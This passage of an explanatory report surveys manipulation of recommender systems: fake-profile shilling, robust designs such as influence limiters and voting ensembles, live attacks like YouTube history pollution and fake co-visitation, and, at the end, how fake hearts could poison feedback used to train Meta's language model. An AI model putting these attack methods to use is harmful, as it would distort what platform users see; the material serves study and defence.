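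Account costs receive much less attention. AlignPoison's 1 per cent is a share of training records, or about 370 fake histories on the Industrial data. If each history needed its own account, the fake accounts would equal nearly 5 per cent of the 7,694 users Zhang and colleagues report for their processed data. None of the three studies estimates what it would cost to register the accounts, get them past identity checks or, if a shop counts only purchases, buy the products.

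Independent confirmation is strongest for the older attacks. Xie's and Nguyen's teams both ran AUSH for comparison and found that it promoted its targets. On BPR-trained recommenders, however, it increased the hit ratio nearly sixfold in Nguyen's test but by only 7 per cent in Xie's. The tests used different MovieLens datasets, target items and list lengths, so both figures could be right. Wang and colleagues had complained in 2023 that comparisons were unfair because researchers processed their data differently, chose different attack settings and often published no code. They built a shared library of attacks, defences and datasets to address the problem.

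The results for SharpAP, AGAS and AlignPoison come from the teams that invented them, so outside checks would help. For example, Xie and colleagues give two different hit ratios, 1.52 and 2.42 per cent, for the same unattacked recommender on the same MovieLens data, a gap about as large as the effect of the strongest attack they tested on that system. Nguyen and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check whether AGAS's accounts look more normal than those of genuine users, and whether a retrained detector would catch them.

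## Recommenders built to limit any profile's influence

Since attackers can adapt to detectors, an operator might instead design the recommender so that a small group of accounts has little influence, whoever runs them. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey of defences, lists training methods with provable guarantees alongside fraud detection. The oldest designs of this kind are meant to make the recommender less sensitive to extreme ratings, but they have no guarantee.

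### Giving outlying ratings less weight

Ordinary matrix factorisation looks for the latent factors that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Because of the squaring, an error of 3 counts nine times as much as an error of 1, so a few extreme ratings can pull the whole fit towards them. Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, replaced the squared errors with M-estimators, a family of statistical methods in which large errors count for less. In a common version, the penalty for an error *e* is

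$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le k \\ k|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & \text{if } |e| > k \end{cases}$$

The penalty is the usual squared error up to the threshold *k*. Beyond that, it grows only linearly with the error *e*, which has the same effect as giving the rating a weight of *k* ÷ |*e*|. If *k* is 1, a rating with an error of 3 gets a third of the normal weight.

Suppose 20 genuine users each rate a film 3, and five fake accounts rate it 5. The ordinary average rises to 3.4, while the M-estimator with *k* = 1 gives 3.25. With 30 fake accounts, the average is 4.2 and the M-estimator gives 4.33, because the fakes are now the majority and the method treats the genuine ratings as outliers.

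Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl concluded that M-estimators did not make recommendations significantly more stable, although their algorithm could produce better recommendations than existing algorithms. One likely reason is that most ratings in a fake profile aren't extreme. In an average attack, the filler ratings are close to each film's average, so their errors are small and they keep their full weight. The target's rating may not stand out either. A 5 for a film with a predicted rating of 3.8 is an error of 1.2, and honest users' ratings often differ from predictions by that much. If 50 similar accounts all give the target a 5, the model can also learn factors that predict a 5 for those accounts, which shrinks their errors.

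### Making raters earn their influence

A recommender can judge raters by whether they have been useful, instead of judging ratings by how unusual they are. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) summarise one such method, the influence limiter, which they had introduced the year before. It borrows from prediction markets, where people win or lose money depending on whether their trades move the market's forecast closer to the truth.

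The limiter can sit on top of an existing recommender. It keeps a separate set of credits for each person who receives recommendations, and processes ratings in the order they arrive. For Alice, it works like this:

1. Every other account starts with a small credit, *c* ÷ *n*. The operator chooses *n*, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and *c*, the total damage to tolerate.
2. When an account rates a book, the recommender calculates how far the rating would move its prediction for Alice.
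3. The limiter allows only part of that move, so that the account can't do more harm than its credit covers.
4. If Alice later rates the book herself, the limiter checks whether the account's rating had moved the prediction towards her opinion or away from it.
5. The account gains credit if it reduced the error and loses credit if it increased it.

A simplified version shows how the credit grows. Let *q* be the prediction before the account's rating, on a scale from 0 (Alice will dislike the book) to 1 (she will like it). Let *q*\* be the prediction if the rating had its full effect, *R* the account's credit, and *y* Alice's eventual verdict, 0 or 1. The limited prediction *q′* and the new credit *R′* are

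$$q' = q + \min(1, R)\,(q^* - q) \qquad\qquad R' = R + (q - y)^2 - (q' - y)^2$$

Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, so a new account has a credit of 0.01. It rates a book, which would normally raise the prediction for that book from 0.5 to 0.9. The limiter allows only 1 per cent of that change, so the prediction rises to 0.504. If Alice likes the book, the account's credit rises to about 0.014, and if she dislikes it, the credit falls to about 0.006. An account that is equally helpful every time has 5 per cent of its normal influence after five ratings, 27 per cent after ten and all of it after 15.

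The squared error on one book can rise by at most the fraction of the move that the limiter allows, and that fraction never exceeds the account's credit. An account can therefore lose no more than its starting credit plus whatever it has earned. If Eve has 100 accounts, together they can add at most 1 to Alice's total squared error, which is equivalent to one prediction going from exactly right to completely wrong.

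Resnick and Sami call a recommender (*n*, *c*)-robust if an attacker with at most *n* fake identities can't cause more than *c* units of immediate damage, summed over all items. They prove that the limiter can meet this standard for any *n* and *c*, under what they describe as mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy. The proof doesn't depend on how many honest raters there are. The limiter also gives raters a reason to be honest, because accurate ratings are the best way to gain influence.

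The theorem limits only net damage, which is weaker protection than it may seem. Eve can rate 15 other books honestly, build up credit, and then use it all to promote her own. Alice's predictions will have improved overall, or worsened by no more than the starting credit, but Eve still gets her book recommended. Wagman and Conitzer's scheme for protecting votes from fake identities limits each participant's effect on any single outcome. Resnick and Sami chose to limit the total instead, so that good raters could become more influential over time.

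Damage is also "immediate" in the theorem's sense only if it affects the prediction for the book being rated. An attacker might instead submit ratings that change how the recommender interprets later ones. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious threat to recommenders than to markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out the later effects. They left it as an open problem.

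### What honest newcomers lose

The limiter can't distinguish a new customer from one of Eve's new accounts, so it largely ignores both. Resnick and Sami proved that the amount of information the system discards from a genuine rater's ratings grows at most in proportion to log(*n* ÷ *c*), so guarding against many more accounts discards relatively little extra information. In the simplified example, a newcomer needed 15 helpful ratings for full influence when the system guarded against 100 fakes. Guarding against 10,000 would raise that to 29.

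In a second paper in 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that every (*n*, *c*)-robust recommender must, in the worst case, discard information from each genuine rater in proportion to log(*n* ÷ *c*). The proof uses attackers who guess at random. If 1,024 accounts guess whether Alice will like each of ten books, on average one will be right about all ten. A system that gave full influence to anyone with ten correct answers would therefore admit about one random guesser. With a million accounts, about one guesser would get 20 out of 20 right. The system can't tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser until the rater's record is long enough to rule out luck, and the length required grows with the number of possible guessers.

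A recommender that is robust against an unlimited number of fake (Sybil) accounts must discard all the information genuine raters provide, however long their records, which makes it useless. The damage limit therefore holds only up to the number of fake accounts the operator planned for. Measures that make accounts harder to open, such as identity checks, help the operator choose a realistic number.

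### Why some algorithms recover from fake data

The influence limiter adds a safeguard to an existing algorithm. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) instead asked whether some algorithms are already hard to manipulate. They found that nearest-neighbour methods can be very easy to manipulate, while a class they call linear algorithms is relatively robust.

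A linear algorithm estimates how likely each possible set of tastes is. When it learns from honest and fake profiles together, its estimate is a weighted average of what it would have learned from each group alone:

$$P_{\text{all}} = (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}} + r\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

where *r* is the fraction of profiles that are fake. Alice's own ratings then shift the weights. Suppose 10 per cent of profiles are fake. The honest data give each of Alice's actual ratings a probability of 0.8, while the fake data give it only 0.5. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the weight on the fake data falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent after five ratings, and to 0.1 per cent after ten. The algorithm never has to decide which profiles are fake. It relies less on whatever has predicted Alice badly.

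Yan and Van Roy measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the predictions with and without the fake data. They average it over the first *n* products that a user rates, and prove that

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

The bound follows from the formula for the weighted average. Whatever the fake data look like, the combined estimate for any set of ratings is at least (1 − *r*) times the honest estimate, so the ratio of the honest estimate to the combined one is at most 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). The logarithm of that maximum limits the total distortion over all products, and dividing it by *n* gives the limit on the average distortion. The bound holds even if the attackers coordinate, know the algorithm and have seen every honest rating.

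A second bound puts this in more familiar terms. If predictions run from 0 to 1, the typical change in a prediction (the root-mean-square change) is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

For a system that only predicts whether people will like a product, this is also the largest possible drop in its share of correct predictions. Yan and Van Roy give the example of a system that is normally right 80 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of the data are fake, it can stay right at least 75 per cent of the time by having each new user rate 21 products before it recommends anything. Strictly, the guarantee covers the average over the first 22 products, and does not apply to the 22nd alone. The formula gives these figures for other fractions:

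| Fake share of profiles | Largest average change over 40 products | Products needed to keep it below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.053 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.093 | 139 |

Yan and Van Roy use a constructed example to show that nearest-neighbour prediction doesn't correct itself in this way. Films come in pairs, and every honest user likes the first film of each pair and dislikes the second, but rates only some of the pairs. The attacker, Eve, copies each honest profile once and fills in the missing pairs with the opposite ratings, so half of all profiles are fake.

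Alice has rated ten pairs of films, and the system has to predict her rating of the first film in the eleventh. It uses the profiles that agree with her on all ten pairs and have rated this film. A third of these are honest, a third are fakes that copied the right answer from the honest profiles, and a third are fakes that rated the pair wrongly. The prediction is therefore 2/3 instead of 1. Once Alice has rated the film, the fakes that were wrong about it are no longer among her nearest neighbours, but other fakes are wrong about the next pair, so the system makes the same error on every new pair, however many films she rates.

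Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms, two of them robust, on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They trained the algorithms on 4,000 genuine users and added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake ones, making up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of all profiles. They gave the fake profiles top ratings for half the films and drew the other ratings from each film's actual distribution. One of the robust algorithms, kernel density estimation, weights each stored profile by how well it matches all of a user's ratings so far. The other, naive Bayes, groups users into types and behaves like a linear algorithm when it has enough data. Both stayed within the theoretical bound for users with up to 40 ratings, while the third, a nearest-neighbour algorithm, far exceeded it.

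The robust algorithms still made use of the data. For users with long histories, naive Bayes was the most accurate of the three algorithms and the nearest-neighbour method was the least accurate. None was competitive with Netflix's own system, though Yan and Van Roy had not tried to make them as accurate as possible.

The bound is less reassuring for a seller whose competitor is attacking one product. Yan and Van Roy state that they give no guarantee for individual products, because they measure distortion over all the products a user rates. The total still loosely limits the distortion for any one film, since at worst all of it falls on that film. In Lam and Riedl's largest attack, 1.3 per cent of the accounts were fake. If users behave as a linear algorithm predicts from its clean data, that share could shift the algorithm's predicted rating for one film by about a third of a star on average.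 Lam and Riedl measured a shift of 1.3 stars on their user-based system.

The distortion is also an average over users, so a small audience can suffer much more than the rest. Suppose 1 per cent of genuine users are fans of horror films, and Eve's accounts, another 1 per cent, all imitate them. Once the algorithm has recognised Alice as a horror fan, about half of the profiles that resemble hers are fake. The bound permits this segment attack because the other 99 per cent of genuine users are hardly affected.

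### Voting among recommenders trained on random users

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, sought a guarantee for each user's list of recommendations. They wanted to end what they call the cat-and-mouse game between attacks and defences. Their method can use any existing recommendation algorithm:

1. Choose a small group of users at random and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Have it recommend one item to each user in the group.
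3. Repeat this many times with different random groups.
4. Give each user the *N* items that the most recommenders chose for them.

A few fake accounts can corrupt only the recommenders whose training groups include at least one of them. The table gives the chance that a random group contains no fakes on the smaller MovieLens dataset, which has 943 genuine users:

| Group size | 1 fake account | 5 fake accounts | 10 fake accounts |
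|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users | 89% | 57% | 33% |
| 200 users | 79% | 30% | 9% |
| 300 users | 68% | 15% | 2% |

The guarantee assumes the worst about every recommender trained on a fake account, namely that the attacker controls its vote completely. Suppose all the clean recommenders would choose the same film for Alice. To push it off her top-ten list, the attacker needs ten other films with at least as many votes each, and so has to divide the corrupted votes among them. If *P* is the share of clean recommenders, Alice's film is safe when

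$$P > \frac{1-P}{10}, \quad \text{that is, when } P > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

Real recommenders don't all agree, so the margin is usually smaller. Jia and colleagues calculate it for each user from the actual votes. They call a system (*e*, *r*)-provably robust for a user if at least *r* of the *N* items it would have recommended stay on the list when an attacker adds up to *e* fake accounts, whatever those accounts rate. They also adapted an earlier method that was designed for classifiers and considers each item separately. On a dataset of 10 million MovieLens ratings, that method could guarantee nothing against even one fake account.

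Accuracy without an attack hardly suffered. The table shows the share of items in the top ten that users had in fact rated, according to ratings the researchers held back:

| Data | Algorithm | One recommender trained on all users | Vote among recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
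| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The method takes a lot of computing, since Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders in their standard set-up, and its guarantee covers few fake accounts. They used groups of 300 for the accuracy figures on the smaller dataset. By the calculation above, groups of that size can't guarantee even one item on a top-ten list against more than six fake accounts. Groups of 200, their usual choice, can do so against up to ten, or about 1 per cent of users. Smaller groups would protect against more, but each recommender would have less to learn from. The numbers are low partly because the guarantee has to hold even if every fake account rates the whole catalogue, which a real operator would notice.

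The guarantee is also poorly suited to shilling. Jia and colleagues designed it for attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, and they leave attacks that promote a chosen item to future work. Unless the system guarantees all ten items on Alice's list, Eve's book can still take one of the places. The calculation also requires ratings known to be free of fakes. An operator who had such ratings for everyone would not need the defence, though Jia and colleagues suggest that a clean sample might be enough.

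### When trust scores help the attacker

Another way to limit unknown accounts is to give each one a trust score and weight its ratings accordingly. O'Donovan and Smyth (2006), in *Is Trust Robust?*, calculated the score from past accuracy. Their system used each profile in turn as the only source of predictions for the other users, and counted how often its predictions came close to their actual ratings. A profile could have a different score for each film. The system then combined trust with similarity, using the harmonic mean of the two as the profile's weight:

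$$w = \frac{2 \times \text{similarity} \times \text{trust}}{\text{similarity} + \text{trust}}$$

O'Donovan and Smyth tested a recommender that ignored profiles whose trust scores fell below a threshold. Earlier work had shown that trust scores could make recommendations more accurate. But when the researchers added fake profiles promoting *Toy Story*, the film's predicted rating shifted much further than it did without trust scores.

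The fake accounts had raised each other's trust scores. Suppose 20 genuine users have rated a film, and five of them liked it enough for a fake account to predict their ratings correctly. Alone, the fake account has a trust score of 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent. If Eve adds 29 more accounts that agree with it, its score rises to 34 ÷ 49, or 69 per cent. Meanwhile, the score of a genuine user who correctly predicted ten of the other 19 falls from 53 per cent to 10 ÷ 49, or 20 per cent, which is well below the fake account's score.

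O'Donovan and Smyth reduced the problem by testing each profile on 100 users instead of all 754 in the training data. They chose the 100 at random, for their diverse tastes, or because their accounts were old. Trust then made the system more robust than ordinary collaborative filtering, and the best version reduced the prediction shift by 75 per cent. Account age stops being useful evidence once attackers start opening accounts in advance. The influence limiter avoids the problem more completely, because only Alice's own ratings can give an account influence over her recommendations.

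Trust can also come from outside the ratings. *Dependable Filtering* describes a recommender in which people state whom they trust, and attackers have influence only to the extent that they persuade honest users to trust them. The number of fake accounts matters much less, since even a thousand accounts have no effect if nobody trusts them. This is consistent with Resnick and Sami's proof, which covers systems that use only ratings. However, a genuine customer with no connections has no influence either.

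### How much can a site afford to ignore?

None of these designs can distinguish an honest stranger from a competent attacker, at least at first, because the two may have supplied identical data. The resulting burden falls on different people in each design. The influence limiter discards much of what new raters contribute. Under Yan and Van Roy's bound, people receiving recommendations must supply ratings before the protection becomes strong. A social network of trust excludes people whom nobody has endorsed.

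*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for communities whose members must repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent member. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of dealings per user, so the worst-case loss per dealing falls as people use the system more. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system.

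Many sites don't have such active users. In the Yelp sample that Deldjoo and colleagues used, the average customer had rated fewer than five businesses. In the simplified example of the influence limiter, an account that had given five helpful ratings of things Alice had also rated still had only 5 per cent of its normal influence. Resnick and Sami suggest combining evidence from several recipients, which would let accounts gain influence sooner, but they had not found a safe way to do so. Until someone does, a site like Yelp would have to ignore most of its customers' ratings or let accounts it knows almost nothing about influence what everyone else sees.

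## What has been observed on real platforms

Almost every result so far comes from researchers adding invented profiles to a stored copy of a ratings table. These experiments show what an attack could do to a particular algorithm, but not whether anyone carries out such attacks or how well they work on a site with millions of visitors and staff who look for fraud. Evidence on those questions is much scarcer, and some of it suggests that fake reviewers on real platforms affect recommendations far less than simulated ones do.

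### A prank at Amazon and a search that found nothing

In December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American television evangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for gay men among the items the book's customers had also shopped for. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* (2002) quotes an Amazon spokeswoman, who said the company had investigated and found that the results were "not that of hundreds of customers going to the same items".

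The magazine concluded that hackers had tampered with the page, but Amazon's statement did not go that far. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a repost of a report by the technology news site CNet, explains that Amazon compiled such lists automatically from what visitors viewed and bought. Pranksters would not have needed to break in. A few of them, or one with a simple program, might have linked the two books by repeatedly visiting both pages. Neither report says who did it or how many visits it took.

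Amazon removed the link after someone alerted it to the listing. The pairing was easy to notice because it was absurd. If a publisher had linked a new diet book to a best-selling one in the same way, customers would have had no reason to complain. The prank continued early the following week, when, according to Christianity Today, people were targeting another set of recommendations on the same page.

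Lam and Riedl mention a second case of abuse at Amazon, and eBay members who bought good feedback from each other to improve their reputations. A long-standing user of their own site, MovieLens, was convinced that people often shilled new films there, and his suspicions partly prompted their study. They searched hard for ratings that looked like such shilling and found none.

This is only weak evidence that MovieLens was free of attacks. Lam and Riedl had no reliable test for shilling and warned that their site could be under successful attack without their knowledge. Even if MovieLens was clean, an online shop might not be, because sellers have more to gain from a recommendation next to a "buy" button than from one on a university's research site.

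### Planting a false history in someone's account

Other researchers have carried out their own small-scale attacks on live services. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues tested what they call a pollution attack on YouTube, Google search and Amazon. The attacker prepares a web page that makes a visitor's browser send requests to YouTube, which then adds videos the visitor never watched to their viewing history. YouTube recommends videos that people with similar histories have enjoyed, so the attacker chooses a false history that will make it recommend the videos they want to promote.

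For the main YouTube test, the researchers picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 videos from each channel to a newly opened account. They then played 114 other videos and checked the suggestions beside each one. YouTube reserved at most two places in each list of suggestions for personalised recommendations. The promoted videos took both places every time, for all 100 channels.

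New accounts are easy targets because they have no genuine history. The researchers also tried to promote a moderately popular channel to 22 volunteers who were long-time YouTube users. Fourteen of them saw at least one of its videos among the suggestions each time they watched a video. Ten volunteers shared their histories, and those who had watched more videos tended to be harder to influence. But one who had watched almost 3,500 videos still saw the promoted channel nearly 80 per cent of the time.

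On Google, the attack added false searches to a person's history to raise a chosen website in that person's results. One version relied on Google's use of very recent searches, and the other tried to change the person's long-term profile. The attack counted as a success if a site already on the first page of results rose at all, or if a site on the second or third page reached the first.

| History used | Site's original position | Successes | Rate |
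|---|---|---|---|
| Recent searches | First page, below the top result | 371 of 846 | 44% |
| Recent searches | Second or third page | 358 of 1,290 | 28% |
| Long-term profile | First page, below the top result | 851 of 4,959 | 17% |
| Long-term profile | Second or third page | 80 of 11,020 | 0.7% |

The long-term figures are somewhat generous because the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each site and counted a success if any set worked. But they required the effect to last through 20 unrelated searches.

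These tests show that large companies accepted false behaviour as real and acted on it. Unlike shilling, though, the attack changes the history of one person, who has to visit the attacker's page, and doesn't affect anyone else's recommendations. The tests therefore can't show whether a few fake accounts could change recommendations across the whole site.

### Fake visits on five live services

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the data that all users share. They targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which sites appear to build by counting how often the same visitor looks at two items. According to a publication by Amazon, its system scored the similarity of items *i* and *j* as

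$$s_{i,j} = \frac{w_{i,j}}{\sqrt{w_i\,w_j}}$$

where *w* with one subscript is the number of visits to an item, and *w* with two is the number of times that visitors looked at both. The division stops very popular items from appearing on every list, but it also helps an attacker with an obscure product.

Suppose a camera and a tripod have 10,000 views each, and 500 people have viewed both. Their similarity is 500 ÷ √(10,000 × 10,000), or 0.05. A seller lists a new camera bag and generates 100 fake views of it, each paired with a view of the camera. The bag's similarity to the camera is 100 ÷ √(100 × 10,100), or about 0.10, so it ranks above the tripod even though it has only a fifth as many shared views. YouTube's system limited this problem by excluding videos with very few views.

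The researchers tested YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each service they chose 40 items at random and tried to promote 20 and demote the other 20. A single computer opened pairs of pages for three weeks. On YouTube it made up to about 2,400 paired visits every 12 hours, or some 100,000 in total at that rate. Demoting an item took more visits than promoting one, because the program had to promote several others until they pushed it off the list.

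By the end, the average promoted YouTube video appeared beside more than 200 other videos, which had more than 600,000 views in total. These videos averaged only about 3,000 views each because the researchers avoided very popular ones. Most of the views came before the attack, so the total is not a measure of the promoted video's audience. The researchers did not measure how many people later saw the recommendation or clicked on it.

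The other services were harder to manipulate or to measure. Fewer attempts succeeded on eBay, partly because the site didn't show items' view counts, so the program wasted visits on items it could not affect. eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users, and the researchers had to open ten accounts by hand. On Yelp, where each list had only three slots, the average promoted restaurant appeared on the pages of more than 20 others. The researchers could not displace some restaurants from these lists, perhaps because those restaurants had paid for their slots.

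Amazon showed view-based lists only for products with few recent sales, and replaced them with purchase-based lists once sales increased. The researchers left out products whose lists changed, so their results don't cover the products that sold best. They also didn't attack the purchase-based lists, because they would have had to buy the items.

The experiment confirms that an outsider can change what a commercial site recommends to everyone by adding false behaviour to its data, as the simulations assume. However, it used page visits instead of ratings, and it tested these services as they were in 2017. The researchers reported the attacks to the companies, which may have changed their systems since.

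### Real suspected fake reviewers

In *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*, Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2021) studied probably fraudulent reviews that real people had posted, whereas in experiments on live sites the experimenter chooses the attack. They trained recommenders on four datasets, once with all the users and once without the suspected spammers, and compared the results.

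The researchers had no confirmed list of fraudsters, so they inferred who the spammers were. Yelp runs a filter that sets suspicious reviews aside, and they treated anyone with at least one filtered review as a spammer. On Amazon, they treated anyone as a spammer who had written a four- or five-star review for which no more than 40 per cent of readers' votes were "helpful". The table shows the size of each dataset and the prediction shift for the suspected spammers' target items. The ratings per user are calculated from the published totals.

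| Dataset | Users | Items | Suspected spammers | Ratings per user | Prediction shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 72 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 0.087–0.159 |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 129 | 20.3% | 1.9 | 0.119–0.160 |
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 29,004 | 3.6% | 1.5 | 0.11–0.130 |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 39,539 | 4.1% | 1.4 | 0.10–0.105 |

The researchers compare these shifts with values of 0.5 to 1.5 in earlier simulations and doubt that a shift of 0.16 of a star is enough to promote or demote a product. Even for Yelp restaurants, where a fifth of the users were suspected spammers, predictions moved less than in Lam and Riedl's simulation of 25 accounts among 7,463 on a user-based system.

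Part of this gap comes from the choice of algorithms. The study tested one item-based method and four kinds of matrix factorisation, but no user-based method. Lam and Riedl's large shifts all came from their user-based system. On their item-based system, push attacks shifted predictions by 0.03 to 0.47, a range that includes the 0.087 to 0.130 Shrestha and colleagues found for item-based prediction.

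In another respect, the figures may overstate the spammers' influence. They average the size of each change regardless of direction, so a rise of 0.1 in one prediction and a fall of 0.1 in another don't cancel out. Removing a group of honest users would also move the predictions a little. The highest shifts on the two Yelp datasets, 0.159 and 0.160, come from BPR, whose scores aren't star ratings. Without BPR, the largest shift is 0.148.

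The effect was most likely small because the accounts had rated so few items. The average account in these datasets had rated fewer than two, while simulated fake profiles rate dozens of filler items. An account that has rated only the product it promotes gives collaborative filtering almost no information, however many such accounts there are. Whoever wrote the review may not have been trying to influence the recommender anyway, since a glowing review can sell a product to people who read it.

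The suspected spammers also did not act as one group. The study removed them all at once and averaged the result over every product that had at least one suspect review. If one seller had organised 50 accounts to promote a single restaurant, the average would largely hide the effect. Some of the suspects were surely honest, since readers may vote against a five-star review because it is badly written or they hated the product.

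Removing the suspects had little effect on the accuracy of most of the recommenders. The typical prediction error of a matrix-factorisation method on the Amazon health data fell from 0.994 to 0.933, but in all other cases the error changed by about 0.01 or less.

The effect of removing the suspects varied between users, which these averages don't show. The researchers scored each genuine user on how closely their ratings matched the estimated quality of the items. A score of 0.4 means the ratings were off by 2.4 stars on average. Among Amazon users at or below that score, removing the suspects made predictions more accurate in 14 of the 19 comparisons with a statistically significant difference. For users with more conventional tastes, removing them generally made predictions less accurate. Suspects and ordinary customers on Amazon gave similar ratings, mostly fours and fives, so the researchers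 think removing the suspects also discarded useful information.

Users with unusual tastes made up 29 per cent of genuine users in the beauty data and 25 per cent in the health data. These percentages measure the size of the group, not the share of Amazon's customers who received bad recommendations because of spam.

So the low prediction shifts show that ordinary review fraud does not work like a well-designed shilling attack. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the same people tried to manipulate the recommender, as researchers did with one computer in the 2017 experiment.

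### When the accounts are real

A coordinated campaign can use real people instead of fake accounts. In one of their YouTube tests, Xing and colleagues uploaded two short videos to a new channel, put both on a web page, and asked volunteers to watch them in sequence, so that YouTube's data would show that people who watched one also watched the other. The videos received only 65 and 68 views. When the researchers then planted the first video in a new account's history, YouTube recommended the second, which it did not recommend to new accounts without that history.

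These volunteers were real people who had watched real videos. A detector that looks for fake accounts would have flagged none of them, because the only unusual thing was that someone had asked them to do it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied a similar possibility in music streaming, where fans of an artist agree on how to arrange songs in their playlists so that a recommender will suggest that artist more often. Each fan has a genuine account and a long listening history, and sincerely likes the music.

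It is not clear that a platform should stop fans from coordinating. When a hundred fans independently add a song to their playlists, they give the recommender the evidence it is meant to use. If the same hundred people agree in a group chat to add it, their data may look almost the same, but the recommender will overestimate how much strangers will like the song. The operator could limit the influence of any hundred accounts without judging their motives, but this would also slow the spread of songs that are becoming popular without coordination.

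### What attacks cost, and what outsiders can't count

The live experiments were cheap. Yang, Gong and Cai used one computer and a service, costing about $10 a month, that disguised its location. In 2013, Xing and colleagues found sellers offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30. The channel that Xing and colleagues promoted to volunteers had 3,552 subscribers and about 2,000 views per video. At the sellers' prices, an attacker could have bought the same numbers for around $11 plus 75 cents per video.

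These prices are old, and they apply to the behaviour that is easiest to fake. Sites can make attacks more expensive by choosing which behaviour their recommenders learn from. Opening a page is free, registering an account takes some effort, and buying a product costs its full price unless the attacker is also the seller and gets most of the money back. eBay's preference for registered visitors and Amazon's use of purchases both made the 2017 attack harder, though the companies may not have introduced them for that reason.

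Attackers also face legal risks. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling fake consumer reviews. A seller who pays for fake profiles with reviews could therefore face legal penalties as well as lose the accounts. But investigators can act only if someone notices the attack and they can trace it to the seller.

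It is still unknown how common shilling is, because outsiders see the recommendations but not the records behind them. Yang, Gong and Cai had to guess from phrases such as "People who viewed this also viewed" that eBay and Amazon used shared visits to make recommendations. Shrestha and colleagues could study Yelp because researchers had access to the reviews its filter rejected, but they had to assume the filter's decisions were correct.

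The number of fake accounts a platform says it has removed is not enough to work out how many remain. Suppose it removed a million. If its detectors catch 90 per cent of fakes, about 110,000 are still active. If they catch 20 per cent, four million are. A rise in removals could likewise mean more fraud or better detection. Telling these cases apart would require checking a random sample of accounts against evidence the detector had not used, such as payment records or login devices, which normally only the platform has.

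## How user feedback changes a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their responses. The developer can use these votes as training data, much as a shop's recommender uses ratings. A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model picks each token according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far, using billions of numbers called weights. A vote can affect what other people read if the developer uses it to adjust the weights or to choose which version of the model to release.

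### From a reaction to a new model

The researchers behind Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, have published an unusually full account of this process. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a heart that people could add to a response by holding a finger on it. They chose hearts over thumbs votes partly because hearts had the strongest link with whether new users were still active in their second week. The procedure was as follows:

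1. Collect responses from real conversations, and label each one according to whether it received a heart.
2. Train a reward model, which scores responses, to estimate the probability that a response will get a heart.
3. Have the language model write four responses to each of many prompts, and train it to make the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty stops it from moving too far from the original model.
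4. Give the new model to some users and the old one to others, and compare how many hearts each receives.

The reward model is necessary because only about one response in 1,000 received a heart. Once trained, it can score any response, including ones no user has seen. To give it enough positive examples, the researchers built a training set of a million responses, 100,000 of them with hearts. The few people who react therefore have disproportionate influence. If a group added 1,000 fake hearts and all of them reached this training set, they would make up 1 per cent of the positive examples.

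Han and colleagues did little filtering. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave low scores to some responses that rightly refused harmful requests. Removing such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so they kept them, including the adversarial ones. They relied instead on two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which they had trained on expert annotators' judgements.

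They then tested three versions of the language model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to the heart reward:

| Weight on hearts | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Change in hearts received | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

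The 28 per cent increase raised the rate from about 1 heart per 1,000 responses to 1.28. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

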